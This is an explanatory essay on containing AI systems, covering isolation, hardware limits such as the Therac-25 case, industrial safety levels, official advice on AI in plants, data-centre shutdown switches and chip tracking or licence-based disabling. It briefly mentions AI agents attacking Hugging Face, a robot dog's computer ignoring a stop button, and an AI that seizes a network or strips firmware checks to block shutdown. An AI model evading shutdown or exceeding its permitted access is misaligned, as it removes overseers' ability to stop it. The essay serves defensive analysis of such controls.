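An AI that can't send anything out is about as safe as an AI can be, but no one would have a reason to run it. Every useful output gives it some influence over the world, so its operators have to decide which outputs are worth the risk.

The length of an AI's answer is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A single bit, yes or no, could kill someone who asks whether a tank is safe to enter. A mathematical proof thousands of lines long may be much less dangerous, because a simple program can check each line, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Computer code is harder to check, and advice about a person's life can be harder still, especially if that person is frightened and alone.

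Isolation also takes time and money. RAND's SL5 puts the security of the weights ahead of keeping the system running, so engineers could not plug in an outside device even to fix a serious fault. Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft, sites that train a model together might have to exchange large amounts of data on physical media, which could make such training impractical. In industrial plants, some machinery shuts down when it loses its network connection, so disconnecting it to stop an intruder could cause the shutdown the intruder wanted. NIST therefore advises companies to work out in advance how much disruption each part of the plant can tolerate.

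Strict isolation might become more practical for the most advanced models. Thiergart and colleagues think these models will increasingly be valuable for research inside the company, in which case fewer of them would need a connection to customers. But a model that does research still has to pass on its ideas. The draft suggests that the most capable model could write general plans for experiments and weaker models outside its enclave could carry them out. Much less data would then have to cross the enclave's boundary, but the isolated model would have a way to act through other machines, so people would have to check the plans.

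Public chatbots can't be isolated in this way. A company could protect a model's weights perfectly and still let millions of people talk to it, and none of the five security levels would have stopped the messages that Hourican received. Machinery is easier to isolate. A power station that only needs to report its readings can send them through a one-way gateway, which would block commands from an AI at head office as it would from any other intruder there.

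## Which limits can be built into hardware?

Isolation keeps most commands from reaching a machine, but some have to get through, so engineers also limit what the machine can do. Such a limit holds against software only if software cannot change it. A program that caps a motor at 1,000 turns a minute can prevent mistakes, but anyone who can rewrite the program can remove the cap. No program can make a six-pole motor connected straight to 50 Hz mains drive itself faster than 1,000 turns a minute, because the motor's construction and the mains frequency set that limit.

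### The Therac-25

The best-known case of a manufacturer moving such limits into software is the Therac-25, a Canadian radiation machine for treating cancer. It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government files.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped build two earlier models by adding a computer to machines that hospitals already used without one. The computer only made them more convenient, and they kept their hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all the old safeguards. Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s.

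The Therac-25 could treat shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, it went straight into the patient. The machine relied largely on software to prevent this. In Tyler, Texas, an operator corrected an entry on the screen so quickly that part of the program did not register the change. The beam was too intense for the dose detectors, which indicated a low dose.

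One of the earlier models, the Therac-20, contained the same programming error. Nobody noticed until after the accidents, because its hardware interlocks had prevented any injury. Such a close comparison is rare in the history of accidents, since both machines had the same error and people died only where the hardware limit was missing.

AECL took a long time to accept that the machine was at fault. The first known victim, a 61-year-old woman in Georgia, told the technician that he had burned her, and he replied that this was not possible. AECL later told two other hospitals that an overdose was impossible. It eventually added a circuit that measures the radiation and shuts off the beam after a single pulse if the level is unsafe. The circuit works even if no one knows which programming error or broken part caused the excess. An FDA official admitted that he could not be certain all the software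 errors had been found, but was confident that the new safeguards would prevent another catastrophe.

Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on software alone, since AECL also investigated complaints poorly and left software errors out of its safety analysis. They also advise manufacturers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. Yet Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that software often replaces such safeguards in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear power plants, and often controls the ones that remain.

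### What each device limits

The simplest protective devices contain no computer. A fuse is a thin piece of metal that melts when too much current heats it. A relief valve has a spring that holds it shut until the pressure underneath pushes harder than the spring. If the valve's disc has an area of 10 square centimetres and the spring pushes with 1,000 newtons, the valve opens at

1,000 N ÷ 0.001 m² = 1,000,000 pascals,

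or about ten times atmospheric pressure. Changing that figure takes a person with a spanner.

A mechanical overspeed trip protects a turbine in a similar way. A spring holds a small weight inside the spinning shaft. The force pulling the weight outwards grows with the square of the speed, so at 110% of normal speed it is 21% stronger. The weight then overcomes the spring, flies out and strikes a lever that shuts off the steam.

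| Device | What it limits | Can software change the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Fuse | Current | No |
| Current limiter | Current to a motor, electrode or other part | No, if fixed components set the limit; yes, if a stored setting does |
| Relief valve | Pressure | No |
| Mechanical overspeed trip | Speed of a turbine | No, but many newer turbines have programmable electronic trips instead |
| Protection relay | Current, voltage or frequency on a power line | Usually yes; older relays made of coils and magnets have no software |
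| Hard-wired emergency stop | Power to a machine's motors | No, unless the button's signal passes through a programmable controller |
| Safety instrumented system | Pressure, temperature or level in a plant | Usually yes |

Current limiters can fit in very small devices, such as brain implants, where they cap the output. An emergency stop button on a factory machine can physically force apart the contacts in the circuit that keeps the motors powered. If the button only sends a stop command to a computer, as on the robot dog in Palisade Research's test, the computer can ignore it.

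Companies have good reasons to choose programmable devices. A digital relay can protect a line in several ways at once, check itself for faults and record what happened. Engineers can test an electronic overspeed trip with a simulated signal, while testing a mechanical one may involve running the turbine too fast, which is risky. But if engineers can adjust a device from an office, an intruder may be able to adjust it too. The attackers behind TRITON, for example, reached a plant's safety controllers.

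A company can keep some of these benefits by making changes depend on a physical action. Many safety controllers have a key switch that blocks new programs unless someone turns it. This works only if staff turn it back afterwards. At the plant that TRITON hit, they had left it in the position that allows changes.

Hardware limits also have gaps. A 13-ampere fuse in a British plug protects the cable from overheating, but it lets through more than 400 times the 30 milliamperes that can stop a heart within a second. A relief valve may stick after years without maintenance, and gas that escapes through it has to go somewhere safe. Cutting the power can be dangerous, for example if an electromagnet is holding up a load. Engineers therefore try to make the unpowered state the safe one, as in a lift where springs close the brakes when the power fails.

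### One accident in a million years

Engineers also estimate how often protective layers will fail. The international standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 define four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a protective function that rarely has to act, such as shutting a gas valve when the pressure gets too high, the level depends on how likely the function is to fail when needed.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
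|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

The standards also set rules for designing, testing and maintaining the equipment, because a calculated figure means little if nobody checks the sensors.

Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years. A relief valve fails 1 time in 100, and an automatic shutdown fails 1 time in 1,000. An accident requires both to fail during the same event:

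0.1 per year × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 0.000001 per year

This is one accident per tank in a million years, so an owner of 1,000 such tanks should expect one accident in 1,000 years.

As with RAND's layers of defence, the layers have to fail independently. If a careless maintenance crew disables both layers in 1 event out of 10,000, the accident rate rises to about one in 90,000 years. Engineers include shared causes like this in their calculations, but an intelligent attacker is harder to include.

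An attacker can disable both layers and then raise the pressure, instead of waiting ten years for it to rise, so the chance that each layer fails by accident no longer matters. Suppose a second programmable shutdown replaces the relief valve, and an attacker capable of defeating both gets in once in 1,000 years. The accident rate is then at least one in 1,000 years, which is 1,000 times the calculated rate, and making either layer less likely to fail by chance would not lower it.

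With the relief valve back in place, the same attacker would succeed only if the valve was faulty. If it still fails 1 time in 100, attacks cause one accident every 100,000 years. This assumes that the valve is large enough for the highest pressure the attacker can create, and that nobody has tricked a technician into blocking it. But a simple mechanical part can add more protection against an attacker than a second computer that fails less often.

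The figure of one successful attack in 1,000 years is made up, and nobody has a good way to measure the real rate. Since 2016, IEC 61511 has required plant owners to assess the security risks to their safety instrumented systems, but they cannot use such an assessment to reliably estimate the frequency of attacks that have never happened.

Leveson objects to such calculations even when there is no attacker. In 1983 AECL put the chance that the Therac-25's computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. After the second accident, it redesigned a small switch and claimed that safety had improved 100,000-fold. Leveson says that in every software-related accident she has investigated or read about in 30 years, managers had concluded from a risk assessment that the accident could not happen. Her sample is biased, because systems with correct assessments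 are much less likely to produce accident reports. Her argument still carries weight for software, because engineers should fix any programming error they know about and cannot measure how often an unknown one will cause a failure.

She prefers the approach of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and excludes predicted probabilities. By 2017 the Navy had lost no submarine in the programme in 54 years, compared with an average of one every three years before it. The programme also changed much else about how the Navy builds and inspects submarines, so the record does not show how much the ban on probabilities contributed. Plants also have to choose between safeguards, and a rough calculation can reveal that one layer provides nearly all the protection.

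### Official advice on AI in industrial plants

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a guide for companies that want to use AI in power stations, water works and similar sites. Australia's cyber security centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these places, mainly because the models may be unreliable and can produce plausible but false answers.

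The agencies accept some uses of AI. Machine-learning programs already help predict when equipment will break, and some controllers run small models to detect unusual readings. Language models are more common on the business network, where they may analyse data that the plant has sent out. The agencies recommend sending this data out without giving the AI system permanent access to the plant's network, and using one-way transfers where possible. An AI that only reads a copy of yesterday's temperatures can't open a valve, though it can still give bad advice.

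If an AI does control equipment, CISA and its partner agencies want a person involved in important decisions. They also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, which is a serious weakness of human approval as a safeguard. An operator who has approved 500 sensible suggestions may not check the next one closely, and nobody can check one closely in two seconds. The agencies therefore also recommend thresholds at which the plant automatically stops relying on the AI and returns to ordinary automation or manual control.

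Manual control works only if staff can still operate the equipment themselves. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, and that false alarms may distract them. Training can include checking the AI's output against an independent source, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine.

Equipment suppliers may also add AI without the plant's owner paying much attention. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and that connection could open a new path into a plant that used to be isolated. The agencies advise buyers to use their contracts to demand details of these features, ask whether the equipment works without a constant connection, and keep the ability to turn the AI off.

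All of this advice is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking any law unless another rule requires the same thing. The agencies also say that current technical standards for AI mostly concern office computing and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment.

### Keeping the AI away from the final decision

Many engineers want to use AI but leave safety to something simpler. In these designs, the AI proposes an action and a conventional controller checks it against fixed rules. An independent guard, with its own sensor and shutoff, cuts the power or fuel if the result is dangerous. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described a well-known version in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complex one goes wrong.

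For example, an AI running an industrial furnace may choose any temperature between 600 and 850 °C to save gas. The controller rejects a request for 1,000 °C, and if someone has tampered with the controller, a separate thermostat shuts the gas valve at 900 °C. The thermostat responds only to temperature, so this protection doesn't depend on understanding the AI or detecting bad intentions.

The guard has to be simple because testing alone can't practically show that a complex one is reliable enough. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including defence, aviation and energy. One of them, who designs driver-assistance systems for cars, aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. To be 95% confident of reaching that rate by testing alone, engineers would need about 300 million hours without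 a failure. That would take a thousand cars driving day and night about 34 years, and a major software update could mean starting again.

Engineers can prove a lot about a simple guard because it has few parts and always responds to the same input in the same way. Bosch and colleagues describe organisations treating the AI model as untrusted and building trust into the system around it. They also suggest that organisations run into problems when they give an AI more authority than their checks can support. This is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis for others to test. Their interviews are mainly about how companies develop software, so they are only indirect evidence about furnaces or turbines.

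The guard stops only the dangers its designers thought of. A chemical plant could mix two substances in the wrong order while keeping every temperature and pressure within its limits. Designers can add rules for combinations and timing, but each one makes the guard more complicated and harder to prove correct. For some tasks, such as talking with a frightened person, nobody has found a simple limit like a furnace's maximum safe temperature.

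### Switching off the AI itself

Another way to stop an AI is to cut the power to its computers. Each rack in a data centre has breakers, and some sites also have an emergency button that disconnects a whole room. Staff can often switch racks off over the network as well. This is quicker than opening a breaker by hand but less safe, because an AI that has taken over the network could interfere with it.

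The cut-off has to sit between the computers and the building's backup batteries and generators, which would keep the computers running if only the grid connection were cut. Once it cuts the power, the computers stop within a fraction of a second. The model's weights survive on storage drives, so the developer can restart it later. A mistaken shutdown is therefore expensive for the developer but seldom disastrous, which is an argument for not waiting until everyone is certain that a shutdown is needed.

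Someone also has to use the switch in time. OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face too late to stop it with a switch. In the September incident, a training run allegedly continued for two hours after OpenAI had detected the problem. A switch would have helped then only if someone on duty had the authority to press it. Leveson recommends making it easy to put a system into a safe state and hard to take it out of one. For an AI, one worried employee might be able to stop the model, but several people would have to agree to restart it.

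Copies on other computers are a bigger obstacle. A popular model runs in many data centres, some of which may belong to other companies. To shut the model down, the developer needs an up-to-date list of every copy and a way to stop each one. The developer can't switch off a stolen copy or an open-weight model that others have downloaded. Stopping the model also doesn't undo what it has already started. A program it installed on someone else's server keeps running, and a person it hired may still do the job.

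Other services may depend on the model by then. If a hospital uses it to decide which patients to see first, turning it off without warning could delay urgent care. CISA and its partners advise plants to have emergency plans that include ways to bypass or replace an AI, and the same advice makes sense for hospitals. Without a rehearsed alternative, managers may keep a suspicious system running because they fear the consequences of stopping it.

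A sudden shutdown of a very large site would also disturb the grid, as happened when data centres in Virginia disconnected in 2024. If there is time, operators can stop the calculations in stages before cutting the power.

### Checking where a chip is

If a dangerous AI was running on computers that nobody had listed, officials would first have to find them. Advanced models need large numbers of specialised chips, and some researchers and politicians want the chips themselves to help. The proposals closest to becoming law concern smuggling. The United States restricts exports of the best AI chips to China, but one estimate puts the number smuggled there in 2024 and 2025 at over 450,000, according to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

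The most promising method, ping-based location verification, relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 km away and can't be in China. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would need at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. However, someone who extracted the chip's secret key could put it on an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would then reply in the chip's place.

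*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the US think tank IAPS, describes this method as less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake. IAPS's researchers also think a software-only version would be feasible and fairly cheap. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five approaches, including video inspections and inventory software. Tavenner reports that only pings and physical inspections met all the researchers' criteria, which included being secure and repeatable. In each of more than 10 million simulated scenarios, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. The researchers would still use inspections to follow up suspicious results.

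Nvidia has begun with a simpler tool, its Fleet Intelligence software. On 30 November 2026 it announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing would have to use the software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A program on the server collects data and sends it to Nvidia (TecnoAndroid, 2026, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*). On the two newest generations of chips, cryptography can also confirm that the parts are genuine. The program can read data but not change anything, so it can't stop a chip.

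The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number thought to have been smuggled in two years. Nvidia has not said what will happen to customers who refuse it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A server's owner also controls its software, so the tool will work best with companies that already follow the rules.

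### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. It passed a House committee 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia's announcement in November makes Foster's account easier to believe, although the new software is less demanding than a secure ping from every chip.

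A US bill would make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or monitor them as inventory. On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century, but this one had not yet become law.

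That choice matters because the Georgetown researchers did not consider inventory software secure enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also allowed periodic inspections, or certificates from American companies that control the chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that a company with advance notice of an inspection could move the evidence. She also thinks the one-year deadline in the March version is too long. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but her objection to announced inspections does not require it.

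Another objection is that a chip's location reveals little about how it is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company or an intermediary linked to China. Location is even less informative for containing an AI, since a chip can be where it should be while running a stolen model. Still, a list of where large groups of chips are would give officials somewhere to start looking.

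### Licences that expire and chips that switch off

Some researchers have proposed chips that need permission to keep working. The maker would issue each chip a digitally signed licence, valid for a fixed time or amount of calculation. The chip would check the signature against a built-in key and slow down or stop when the licence ran out. With remote disabling, the chip would instead work until it received a signed command to stop.

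An AI that had taken over a data centre could block a stop command by disconnecting the chips from the internet, but chips that need a licence would still stop when it ran out. A power cut at the licensing office could also eventually stop every chip that depends on it.

The length of a licence determines how useful it is in an emergency. If licences last 30 days and expire on different dates, only about one chip in six will stop within five days, roughly the time the agents spent attacking Hugging Face. One-day licences would stop every chip within a day, but a one-day failure at the licensing office could halt hospitals, banks and laboratories around the world.

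Parts of the technology already exist. Intel has sold server processors with extra features that customers unlock by buying a licence. In 2022, Russian soldiers stole tractors and harvesters from a dealer in Ukraine, and the thieves later found that the machines had been locked remotely. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes mature methods that can restrict where a chip works. But a chip that has to resist a government with a well-equipped laboratory needs much stronger protection than a tractor. There is also no public sign that any leading AI chip has such a licence or off switch. In August 2025, Nvidia said its chips have no kill switches and should not have them.

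Nvidia's main argument was that hackers and hostile states could exploit an off switch. Whoever stole the signing key could disable a country's AI computers in minutes. The maker could divide the key among several people in different places, which would make theft harder but also slow an urgent shutdown.

The people who legitimately hold the key might abuse it too. In 2023 security researchers in Poland reported that trains made by Newag contained code that stopped them from running after repairs at competitors' workshops. Newag denied this. A government could threaten to switch off another country's chips during a trade dispute. Even the suspicion that chips contain such controls has consequences. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* discusses whether built-in controls would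 damage foreign trust in American technology.

Supporters reply that good controls could allow more exports. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that without location checks there will be either a broad ban or widespread smuggling. It also says that pings protect privacy, which is plausible because the time a chip takes to reply does not reveal what it is calculating. This argument would not apply to a licence that limited particular kinds of calculation, because enforcing it would require a closer examination of the chip's work.

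A control on a chip is only as strong as the part that enforces it. If updatable firmware checks the licence, anyone who can install altered firmware may be able to remove the check, and a thief who has the chip has years to try. Building the check permanently into the circuits would prevent this, but then the maker could not correct a mistake in it without replacing the chip.
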